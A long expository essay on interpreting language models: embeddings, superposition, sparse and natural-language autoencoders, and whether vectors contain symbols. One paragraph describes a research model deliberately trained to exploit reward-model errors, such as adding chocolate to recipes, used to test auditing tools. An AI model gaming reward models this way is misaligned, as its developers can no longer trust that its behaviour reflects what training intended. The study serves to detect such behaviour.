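The dot product of "cat" and "animal" was 5 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 22. After the rotation it is 2.83 × 1.41 + 4.24 × 4.24, which is also 22 apart from rounding. The rotation preserves the other dot products and the length of every vector too, so the cosine similarities and the k-means clusters don't change. But the labels "animals" and "medicine" no longer fit the two numbers. The first number is now a single scale from medicine to animals, and the second is the same for all four words.

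Word2vec's training objective depends only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together leaves it unchanged. Two training runs with different random starting values can therefore give "cat" unrelated coordinates but much the same neighbours. In a full language model, rotating the static embeddings would disrupt the layers, but rotating the layers' weights to match would largely undo this. The 300th number in a static embedding therefore usually has no meaning by itself. Only properties that survive rotation, such as distances and relative directions, are good candidates for a description.

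Neurons are an exception. A neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and applies a function to the result. Because the function acts on each neuron's sum separately, rotating a group of neurons changes what the layer computes. Each neuron is therefore a distinct part of the model, and people can reasonably ask what it does.

### More features than dimensions

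A model may need to represent far more properties, or features, than its vectors have dimensions. It can do so by giving each feature a direction that is only roughly at right angles to the others, an arrangement called superposition. In two dimensions, for example, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (-0.5, 0.87), C = (-0.5, -0.87)

A later layer can check which features are present by taking the dot product of the vector with each direction. If only B is present, the results are -0.5 for A, 1 for B and -0.5 for C, so accepting only positive scores gives the right answer. This rule also works when any two features are present. It fails when all three are present, because their vectors add up to zero. Superposition therefore causes few problems as long as few features occur at once, and in thousands of dimensions the directions can interfere much less than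 these three do.

The numbers are hard for a person to interpret because a single number can represent several features. A first entry of -0.5 could come from B or from C. Early work on image models found neurons that seemed to work this way, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In late 2026, researchers disputed whether superposition explains such neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata attributed them to flaws in the early image model's design and weak tools for studying it. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper on language models by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reported that neurons were sparse and predictable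 and could be described concisely.

Some neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts only because people label them by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't mention the name. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

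However, a model's whole computation can be hard to describe even when its individual neurons are clear. Tigges and colleagues measured how many neurons one model needs for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same small rise in prediction error. The share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more neurons in total.

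The vectors still have superposition even when individual neurons are clear. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and all of them add their results to vectors with 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 of the directions they add can be at right angles to one another. A reader with a good label for every neuron could still be unable to tell from a single vector which neurons had contributed to it.

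### Several kinds of likeness at once

A cluster can also lack a name because the distance between vectors combines several kinds of similarity. Suppose the first number of a vector is 0 for colours and 2 for animals, and the second is 0 for lower case and 3 for a capital letter. Then "Orange" is (0, 3), "orange" (0, 0), "Cat" (2, 3) and "cat" (2, 0). Capitalisation separates these points more than meaning does, so the best division into two groups puts "orange" with "cat" and "Orange" with "Cat", and neither group has a shared meaning.

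Real clusters mix such grounds less neatly. For example, Grindrod and Grindrod found RoBERTa clusters of colours and flavours in separate capitalised and lower-case versions. English has no noun for "a lower-case word that names a colour, a flavour or a material", but that phrase may describe the cluster quite well. The single patterns that Zhao and Thrampoulidis extracted from real text are harder to describe, since often there was no obvious phrase for them either.

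### Points that are not words

Tokens are isolated points, and nearly all of the space around them is empty. A region of this space can have a definite position relative to the clusters but contain no word to name it. In the LessWrong post *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) explored these regions in GPT-J, an open model with 50,257 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.

The experiment used the model's ability to define words. mwatkins gave it a prompt of the form "A typical definition of '...' is", but replaced the static embedding of the quoted word with an invented vector. The invented vectors were random points at 112 chosen distances from the average of all the token embeddings, with 100 points at each distance. Almost all real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from this average. The definitions depended on the distance:

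| Distance from the average | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| about 1 | members of groups, people in authority, states of being |
| about 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, pieces of metal or cloth |
| over 500 | members of a group with a common characteristic |

Variety was greatest at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the shell where the tokens are. Members of the British royal family and people who were not Jews also appeared repeatedly. mwatkins suggested, with reservations, that the layers might form a crude scheme of basic categories.

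A second set of experiments, in *Mapping the semantic void II* (mwatkins, 2024), started from real words. mwatkins moved the vector for "broccoli" towards and away from the average. GPT-J still described a vegetable at every step from a distance of 0.54 to more than 100, but at just under 0.53 the definition changed to a member of the British royal family. On the line from "radio" to "laundry", the definitions concerned broadcasting for the first half, then became "a place where people go to buy or sell things", and then a place for washing clothes. Most pairs had a fairly sharp border like this, with no blend of the two ideas. "Laos" and "trumpet" were an exception, because between them GPT-J described a trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia.

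Readers of the posts proposed several explanations. The shells need no special cause, because in thousands of dimensions the distances from a random cloud of points to any fixed point fall within a narrow band. mwatkins accepted this, but it doesn't explain the definitions.

Another proposal, from the commenter jacob_drori, involves layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before the layers use them. Under this proposal, an early layer marks the quoted word as the thing to define, and a later layer detects the mark. If the inserted vector is enormous, rescaling shrinks the mark to almost nothing, and the later layer cannot identify a word to define. A vector close to zero would also leave it with nothing to define, which would explain why the definitions at both extremes are so similar. jacob_drori had not tested this.

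mwatkins replied with a simpler prompt, which asked for the definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. It contained only ordinary tokens, so no vector was abnormally large or small, but GPT-J again described a member of a group. The unmodified prompt produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy" from GPT-4's base model, the version without training to follow instructions. In *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?*, mwatkins extended the tests to sixteen models in all. Eight of them defined some random points as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and two of the eight gave the same definition for the empty quotation marks.

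This reply shows that unusual vectors aren't necessary for the effect. It counts less against the broader idea that the model lacks information about the word, since empty quotation marks provide none. Some real tokens also support that idea. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and a few dozen others were so rare in training that their vectors probably stayed near their random starting points, and GPT-3 defined several of them in the same generic way.

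The strangely specific definitions may come from the way the program selected tokens. In most of the tests, it took the most likely token at every step. One commenter pointed out that a vague beginning such as "a person who is not a member of the" has very few likely continuations. "Church" is one, and after "Church of" the likely choices are "England" and "Jesus Christ". Each step is reasonable, but the finished definition is bizarre. The commenter predicted that the definitions would vary more if the program drew tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

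The prompt also affects the definitions. When mwatkins began with "According to the dictionary", about 90 percent of the definitions for vectors very close to the average became "to be" or "to become", and definitions about a person outside a group disappeared. If a position stood for a concept, the prompt's wording should not change the definition so much. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for a hidden scheme of nameless concepts, and better evidence that a model will produce a fluent definition for a vector even when there may be nothing to define.

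### Directions between opposites

Directions are easier to name than points. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, took directions from pairs of opposites and compared them with human judgement. For a scale such as kind to cruel, they used ten pairs of words with similar meanings, scaled the difference between the vectors in each pair to length 1, and averaged the results:

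d = average of (a⁺ - a⁻) / |a⁺ - a⁻|

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the static embeddings of the two opposites, and a word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and d. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, and the comparison covered 301 words on 28 scales. In three sizes of Gemma 3, the correlations between the words' positions and the human ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Opposites may be close together by cosine similarity, but the small difference between their embeddings has a meaningful direction.

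The 28 scales also overlapped heavily. For example, people in the survey tended to rate the same things as both good and healthy. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that ratings on many such scales reduce to about three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar reduction in Gemma, where three patterns accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variation across all 28 scales, compared with about 11 percent if the scales were unrelated. The first pattern was again good or bad and the third roughly matched activity, but the second was closer to vividness than to strength, with "spicy" and "fiery" at one end and "plain" at the other.

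This is the best evidence that people can describe part of the space's organisation in words, but that part is limited. The 28 scales came from research on attitudes and impressions, and nobody could tell from a word's positions on them that it names a vegetable. The three patterns also accounted for only about half of the variation. And because the method begins with words, it can detect only directions that already have names.

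Even a good name for a direction doesn't describe everything that changes when a word's vector moves along it. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, moving a vector one unit along the first also moves it 0.3 units along the second. To test whether this affects a model's behavior, Kozlowski and colleagues shifted the vectors of words such as "winter" along one scale by about a third of the vectors' length, then restored the original length. They asked the model whether it associated the word more with, say, "kind" or "cruel", and compared the probabilities of the two answers before and after the shift.

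Shifting "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. Across pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the smallest model, they averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The larger models showed the same relation, but with weaker effects.

These side effects followed human associations, whereas superposition could produce side effects between unrelated features at random. The more closely people's ratings linked two scales, the more similar their directions tended to be in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.76. Whitening, the change of coordinates that Park and colleagues used, reduces the side effects, but it also lowered the average match with human ratings by about 20 percent. The direction for "beautiful" seems to partly represent that beautiful things are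 often kind, pleasant and good. If so, a label such as "beautiful" is correct but incomplete, and a more complete one would have to mention the other scales and how much each contributes.

### Writing labels and checking them

Grindrod and Grindrod labelled RoBERTa's clusters by hand. This method is too slow to cover everything in a large model, and the person labelling may overlook weaker examples that don't fit the chosen label.

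A sparse autoencoder is the first step towards automating the work. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal vectors, also called activations, as combinations of learned features. There are many more features than dimensions, but only a few are active for any one vector. For a vector h, it computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b)
ĥ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, b and c are fixed vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most of the numbers in f at zero, usually by adding a penalty for their total size. Suppose the rows of E and the columns of D are the three directions A, B and C in the plane, and b and c are zero. Then the vector (-0.5, 0.87), whose two numbers are hard to read separately, becomes f = (0, 1, 0), where only feature B is active.

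The features still have no names, so a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a label, and a program tests the label. In one common test, a second model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open system for this work and five new ways of scoring labels. One of these methods changes the feature and checks whether the label fits the effect on the output, which could detect a case like the "John" neuron.

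A good score shows that a label predicts a feature's behaviour, but the features depend on the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained with a different number of features or a different penalty can divide the same vectors differently. It may also have no feature for a concept that was rare in its training data, so a list of accurate labels can still lack the most important one.

### Turning activations into text

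Several newer tools have a language model describe the vector in sentences instead of relying on a fixed list of features. *LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Its training examples pair activations with questions that the researchers can answer from the original text. This limits such tools to properties for which somebody already has a question and an answer.

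Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without such answers. They start with two copies of a Claude model from Anthropic. One receives an activation and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for keeping the reconstruction close to the original. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation contains, so accurate reconstruction serves as the standard for a good description.

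The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 - (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that ignored the description and always produced the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. After preliminary training on ordinary summaries of text, the score was 0.3 to 0.4. The main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

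These scores would mean little if the two copies had developed a private code, so the researchers tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning. Changing the descriptions could also change the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and carrots to cheese. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The new rhyme was about a mouse or a house in roughly half of the attempts.

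A description can help reconstruction and still contain false statements. The descriptions often said false things about the text, and further training did not make this less frequent. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But false statements on a related subject also helped, since naming the wrong Korean chronicle can still bring the reconstruction closer to the right region of the space.

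One test compared the natural language autoencoder with a sparse autoencoder on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The sparse autoencoder's fixed list of features covered individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder produced sentences that mentioned known biases in reward models, and an automated investigator could use those sentences to identify the cause of the habits.

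Some of the success may not come from the activations, though. The copy that wrote the descriptions began as the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the supposed errors. It could have drawn part of the explanation from those weights, much as GPT-J produced definitions for points that may have had none. Tools that answer questions have a similar weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question could shift the tools' scores by about 10 percent, and some answers were made up but worded confidently.

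Other methods give shorter but more limited descriptions. The Jacobian lens estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect later output and lists the tokens it would make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The result is still a list of tokens, so a concept without its own token can appear only as tokens for related concepts.

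Interpretability research at the large AI companies has moved towards tools that are useful before they are complete. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing whole networks into understandable parts to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that researchers are making progress on translating activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these translations but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

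### New words for machine concepts

All these tools describe a model's vectors in words that people already have. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued against this restriction in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They proposed inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack, and for human concepts that people want to convey precisely to models. A useful new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to carry information.

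Their method adds a new token to a model and trains only its embedding. As in mwatkins's experiments, the embedding is a point that previously had no word, but its position comes from training rather than chance. One of their new words controlled the length of a model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied. These examples show that a model can use a word for a chosen concept without changes to its other weights. They don't show that people can learn a concept from a model in this way, because people already understood length and variety.

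People do learn words for groupings that once had none, such as "collocation", Firth's word in linguistics for habitual co-occurrence. A reader who saw many examples of RoBERTa's grouping of colours and flavours might learn to recognise it, and could then name it. The name would be worth having only if the grouping explained something about the model's behaviour.

### A missing label and an impossible description

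The difficulty of naming clusters supports the claim that many of them have no short label yet, but not that they are impossible to describe. Anyone can describe a k-means cluster exactly by listing its tokens, or by giving the coordinates of all the centres and the rule that each token belongs to the nearest one, though neither description would help a person understand the cluster.

A more serious version of the claim is that no description short enough for a person to grasp could be accurate. This is true for exact vectors. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, while 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 8,300 bits, even in an unreadable code. Ordinary sentences carry far less, so they cannot fully specify such a vector.

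But people rarely need that much precision. A description of a face is useful even if a stranger couldn't draw the face exactly from it. At scores of 0.6 to 0.8, a few paragraphs can recover most of the variation in some activations. Some of the rest may be hard to put into words, and some may be missing because training was imperfect, since the scores were still rising slowly as training continued. These results are also for vectors from particular passages, whereas a description of a cluster has to fit all its members and exclude other tokens.

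A fair test would give people a description of a cluster and ask them which new tokens belong to it. Someone told to expect colours and flavours would probably accept "purple" and "chocolate" but reject "wooden", one of the five tokens nearest the centre. Adding "materials" to the description would correct that answer, and testing more tokens would show whether a few such additions are enough or the list of exceptions keeps growing.

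## Whether the vectors contain symbols after all

People use the names of clusters as symbols, but the model works the same without those names. It may still have symbols of its own, meaning discrete items that stay the same wherever they occur and that rules can combine. The phrase "knowledge without symbols" assumes that it has none. Single words are a poor test of this assumption because symbols are most useful in combination. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a system that understands both has to keep track of which animal does the chasing.

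### Why thought seems to need parts

In the 1980s a growing number of researchers, known as connectionists, modelled the mind as a network of simple units that excite or inhibit one another. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected that such a network could not explain thought. They started from the observation that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Language is systematic in the same way. A native speaker who can say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat can also say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a tourist with a phrase book might know how to say only the first.

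The next premise is that systematicity needs an explanation, and that the only good one is that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. If the thoughts had no parts, a person's ability to think one would be no reason to expect that they could think the other, just as understanding "rabbit" is no reason to expect them to understand "tree".

The last premise is that connections between nodes don't supply such parts. Suppose a network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites a node labelled "A". The network draws a correct inference, but the first node doesn't contain the second. The labels are only for the reader, and changing them wouldn't change how the network runs. In a symbolic machine, the expression "A and B" literally contains "A", and one rule takes the machine from any expression "P and Q" to P. Spreading a node's content over many units doesn't change the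 argument, because a piece of the pattern is a part in the relevant sense only if it has a meaning of its own.

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts, but they accepted that a network could be the hardware on which a symbol system runs. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, describes the result as a dilemma for connectionists: either they fail to explain systematic thought, or they explain it by building a symbol system out of network units and so offer no alternative to symbol systems.

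Fodor and Pylyshyn exempt vocabulary from their argument, which matters for word clusters. They point out that vocabulary isn't systematic, since a person can learn what "cat" refers to without knowing what a deciduous conifer is. Their argument therefore applies to how a system combines words and leaves open how it stores them.

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, published the main connectionist alternative in the same year. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the numbers in a network stand for features finer than words, which he called subsymbols. The network has many subsymbols where a symbolic theory has one symbol. Instead of strict rules, it has soft constraints, which are numerical preferences that other preferences can outweigh. Satisfying thousands of them at once can produce behaviour that a strict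 rule describes closely. On this view, a rule of grammar, like a law of large-scale physics, approximates the underlying process accurately enough for most purposes.

Fodor and Pylyshyn cited Smolensky's paper and answered that finer features are compatible with either kind of system and don't by themselves give a thought any parts. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had never given up structured representations and had often tried to build them into networks. The most relevant attempt here is Smolensky's own tensor product, which he first presented in 1987.

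### Binding words to roles

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to add up the vectors of its words. If "cats" is (5, 1) and "dogs" is (4, 3), their sum is (9, 4) in either order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" therefore get the same vector, since both also add the vector for "chase". Better word vectors would not help, because addition ignores order.

Smolensky's solution gives a vector to each role as well as to each word, or filler. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, -1). The tensor product of a filler and a role, written with the sign ⊗, is the list of all products of an entry of one with an entry of the other:

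cats ⊗ subject = (5×1, 5×1, 1×1, 1×1) = (5, 5, 1, 1)

dogs ⊗ object = (4×1, 4×(-1), 3×1, 3×(-1)) = (4, -4, 3, -3)

Adding the two gives a vector for the whole sentence. The verb is the same in both sentences, so the example leaves it out:

| | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| sum of the word vectors | (9, 4) | (9, 4) |
| sum of the tensor products | (9, 1, 4, -2) | (9, -1, 4, 2) |

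A later step can recover the words. To find the subject, it takes the four numbers in pairs, multiplies each pair by the subject role entry by entry, adds the two products, and divides by the role's squared length, which is 2. For the first sentence this gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and (4 - 2)/2 = 1, which is the vector for "cats". Doing the same with the object role gives (4, 3), the vector for "dogs". For the second sentence, the subject role gives "dogs" and the object role gives "cats".

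No single entry of (9, 1, 4, -2) stands for cats or for the subject, so a person looking at the numbers would not suspect any structure in them. Cosine similarity would not reveal it either. The two sentence vectors have a cosine of 0.90 because "cats" and "dogs" are similar. Even so, one can fully recover who is chasing whom from either vector.

Tensor products show that a vector can have structure, but not that a network will learn to use that structure. Over the next few years, connectionists offered several models in answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) observed that it was generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

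### A formula in place of the model's vectors

Smolensky and three colleagues returned to the question with present-day language models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether models that nobody designed to use tensor products use them anyway. Their method, DISCOVER, begins with a guess about the fillers and roles in a text. It then fits this formula to the model's vectors:

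E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + ...) + b

Each f is a filler's vector, each r is a role's vector, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result into the model's coordinates. Training adjusts all of these to bring E as close as possible to the vector that the model computes for the same text. The researchers then replace the model's vector with E and check whether the rest of the computation still gives the right answer.

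The method can fail, as their tests show. They trained small networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. When the roles were positions counted from both ends of the list, the formula could replace the vectors of one type of network with at least 99.98 percent accuracy. It did poorly when the positions were counted only from the left. A formula without positions also failed, except in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

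They then studied seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b. In these models the vector at a full stop can draw on the whole sentence before it. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone, then gave the decoder the formula's vector instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", with 80 possible nouns and 16 verbs, the decoder reconstructed the sentence perfectly from either vector. For more complicated sentences, roles based on position worked much better than roles based on grammar. So these vectors seem to record a word's position, such as second from the left, more than its grammatical role, such as subject.

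As with a probe, however, the language models may not use the information that the decoder reads. A second experiment tested this with GPT-OSS-20b alone, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three language tasks, which were turning sentences into the passive, changing their tense and turning them into questions. At every layer, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the input with vectors from the formula, but kept those for the instructions and other fixed text. Each token's vector had to represent that token and all earlier ones, in roles specific to the task. GPT-OSS normally gets 76 percent of the logic problems right and at least 94 percent on the other tasks. With the formula's vectors, its average accuracy on each task fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

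### Moving one adjective

If a sentence's vector is a sum of bound pairs, it should be possible to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Take "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues subtract the formula's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. GPT-OSS should then behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They tried 31 types of edit, including these:

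| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in an arithmetic problem | 98 percent |
| Move a letter from one list to another in a program | 95 percent |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98 percent |
| Move a phrase such as "near the gardener" | 89 percent |
| Move a clause such as "who recommended the astronauts" | 96 percent |
| Average of all 31 types | 90 percent |

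Some of these edits require other changes in the sentence. For example, when a clause moves from a plural noun to a singular one, its present-tense verb has to change form. Edits worked well when they respected the structure of the sentence, but mostly failed when they followed only the order of the words.

The researchers also tried editing only the vectors of the word they wanted to change, leaving its traces in other tokens' vectors as they were. Replacing one word with another still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less well. So in GPT-OSS, a word's identity is mostly in its own vectors, while its role is spread over the sentence.

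The formula could still be a disguised list. The model might have unrelated vectors for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, rather than combining "cats" with a role, and DISCOVER could have memorised both. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting the formula, then tested it on texts that contained them. In the letter experiments, for example, none of the texts used for fitting had C in third place.

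If the model's vectors were just a list, the formula could do no better than chance at matching leftover words to leftover places in unfamiliar pairs. With three such pairs, chance gives the right answer one time in six. The formula did much better than chance for all seven language models and for every task in GPT-OSS except arithmetic. On artificial vectors whose structure the researchers knew, it generalised to unfamiliar pairs only when the vectors combined fillers with roles.

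### Whether a good approximation is enough

These results are strong evidence against the view that the vectors are an unstructured blend of associations. Whether they also show that the vectors contain symbols depends on what counts as a symbol.

Fodor and Pylyshyn require a complex symbol to contain its parts, and those parts to cause the system to behave as it does. The edits provide considerable evidence that the vectors meet the second condition. Whether they meet the first is harder to judge. The expression "A and B" contains the letter A at a definite place, whereas (9, 1, 4, -2) is the sum of (5, 5, 1, 1) and (4, -4, 3, -3) but also of countless other pairs of vectors. The first pair is special because later steps process the sentence as made of those two pieces. Whether the vectors count as symbols therefore depends on whether parts can be defined by their effects or must be something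 a person could point to.

The researchers also supplied the roles. In the second experiment, their own program analysed each text and assigned every word a role such as "adjective modifying the direct object". The close fit shows that the model's vectors vary with this analysis, but not how the model arrives at it, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products. Their formula also covers a family of methods for binding fillers to roles, so its success can't show which one a model uses. Finally, a short program could solve every one of their tasks perfectly. They leave most everyday language, which such a program couldn't handle perfectly, for future work.

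They conclude, in a version of Smolensky's 1988 position that they call limitivism, that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. One piece of evidence is that the edits succeed only 90 percent of the time. But some failures may come from errors in the fitted formula, in which case the model could be more symbolic than the success rate indicates.

The full-stop experiment provides more surprising evidence. The decoder correctly reconstructed 71 percent of complicated sentences from the vectors of GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96 percent from the formula's approximations of those vectors, even though it had learned only from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors have an imperfect symbolic structure and that the formula supplies a clean version. That seems right about word order. But the formula also removes everything else in the vector, which may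 include information that helps the model continue the sentence, such as how plausible the sentence is or what it is about, even if this is noise to a decoder that only has to repeat it.

Systematic vectors also don't guarantee systematic behaviour. The researchers withheld combinations from the formula but not from the language models, which had probably been trained on most of the words in many positions. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. They suggest that networks may develop combinable vectors only for the combinations in their training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this is their complaint. A symbol system that can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John", whereas a network may need examples of both.

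### Linking words to a described scene

McCoy and colleagues studied how a model binds words to roles. A model may also need to connect a word to something in its surroundings, and Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, followed this ability as it developed. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had one token in the notes and a different one in speech. Nothing in the input showed that the two tokens for "book" were related, so a model trained from scratch had to learn the connection.

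The models had to complete a remark such as "I love this" after a note that the child had asked for a new book, and again after a note that mentioned something else, such as a toy. The researchers measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. The difference in surprisal between the two cases shows how much the matching note helps. Across 100 nouns, this benefit grew throughout training in transformers but hardly grew in LSTMs, an older type of network that has to compress everything it has read into one running state.

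Co-occurrence could explain the benefit if the benefit were larger for words whose two tokens often appear in the same passage. Early in training this was increasingly the case. Later the relation weakened while the benefit continued to grow, and Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully account for it. This rules out a benefit that simply follows the number of shared passages, but the model may still have started learning the connections from co-occurrence. Suppose the two tokens for "book" share a thousand passages and those for "zipper" only fifty. At first the model learns only the connection for "book", so the number of shared passages predicts the benefit. Once it has learned both, that number no longer predicts which word benefits more, although the model learned each connection from passages where the two tokens occurred together.

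The evidence about the mechanism is better. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Wu and colleagues found heads in the middle layers that carried information from "book" in the notes to the place where the model was about to predict the spoken "book". After 20,000 training steps, the average surprisal was 4.77. Switching off these heads, about seven on average, raised it to 5.62, while switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76. They also found similar heads in a model that received photographs instead of notes.

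Such a head retrieves a particular item from the context. Closeness in a cluster can't do this, because it makes "book" similar to "magazine" whatever the child asked for. The researchers acknowledge that, in the version with notes, both tokens are text, so the experiment is as much about connecting one symbol with another as about connecting a word with the world. Whether even the photographs would give a word its meaning is a philosophical question.

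### Where the symbols might be

One reading of this evidence is that language models have no symbols. All their operations are numerical, and a symbolic formula is a convenient summary that researchers fit afterwards and that sometimes fails. The experiments on property inheritance support this reading, because models were influenced by how much a bee resembles a bird, and a rule based only on is-a(bee, bird) would not be. On this reading, a model represents everything, including sentence structure, with the same kind of geometry as the clusters. But if the formula were only a summary, it would be hard to explain why moving an adjective works 98 percent of the time, and why subtracting one of the formula's terms has just the effect that removing a symbol would have.

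Another reading is that vectors can realise symbols, more exactly in some areas than in others. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that models treat grammar almost discretely and word meaning by degrees. The same kind of unit can do both. The sigmoid function σ(x), which word2vec also uses, changes gradually when x is small, rising from 0.62 to 0.73 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. Between 6 and 12 it rises only from 0.998 to almost exactly 1, so training can make a unit behave almost like a switch.

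Boleda's examples come from a large body of experiments. In one translation model, changing a single neuron switched a French verb from past to present tense. In GPT-2 Small, a group of attention heads completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by detecting the name that occurs twice, suppressing it and copying the other. These steps depend on which name is repeated, not on what the names mean.

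Boleda counts a process as nearly discrete if a small, identifiable part of the network handles one piece of linguistic information, and admits that this definition is fuzzy. McCoy and colleagues use a different standard. Their edits change every number in a vector, so their symbols need not be in any small part of the network. A neuron for the past tense could meet Boleda's standard without combining with anything. The two lines of research support the same general view but don't confirm each other's findings.

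On a third reading, the symbols are the words that the model reads and writes. Mansfield and Wilcox (2024), in *Looking forward*, describe such networks as having symbolic inputs and outputs with a great deal of non-symbolic machinery in between. A token has several properties of a symbol before the model computes anything: it is discrete, its index number is arbitrary, and it is the same wherever it occurs. Each token the model writes also becomes part of the text it reads next, so a chain of reasoning can pass through written words at every step. In 1988, Smolensky also located symbols in language. He regarded explicit rules as a cultural achievement that stores knowledge outside any one person, so that even a novice can apply it reliably.

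Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, makes the strongest case for this reading. He argues that although the networks themselves are not symbolic, only those trained extensively on natural language have become good at reasoning across many subjects. He attributes this to how much language leaves out. *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes, roughly as much as 30 seconds of poor-quality video. Leaving out so much irrelevant detail makes it feasible to predict what comes next.

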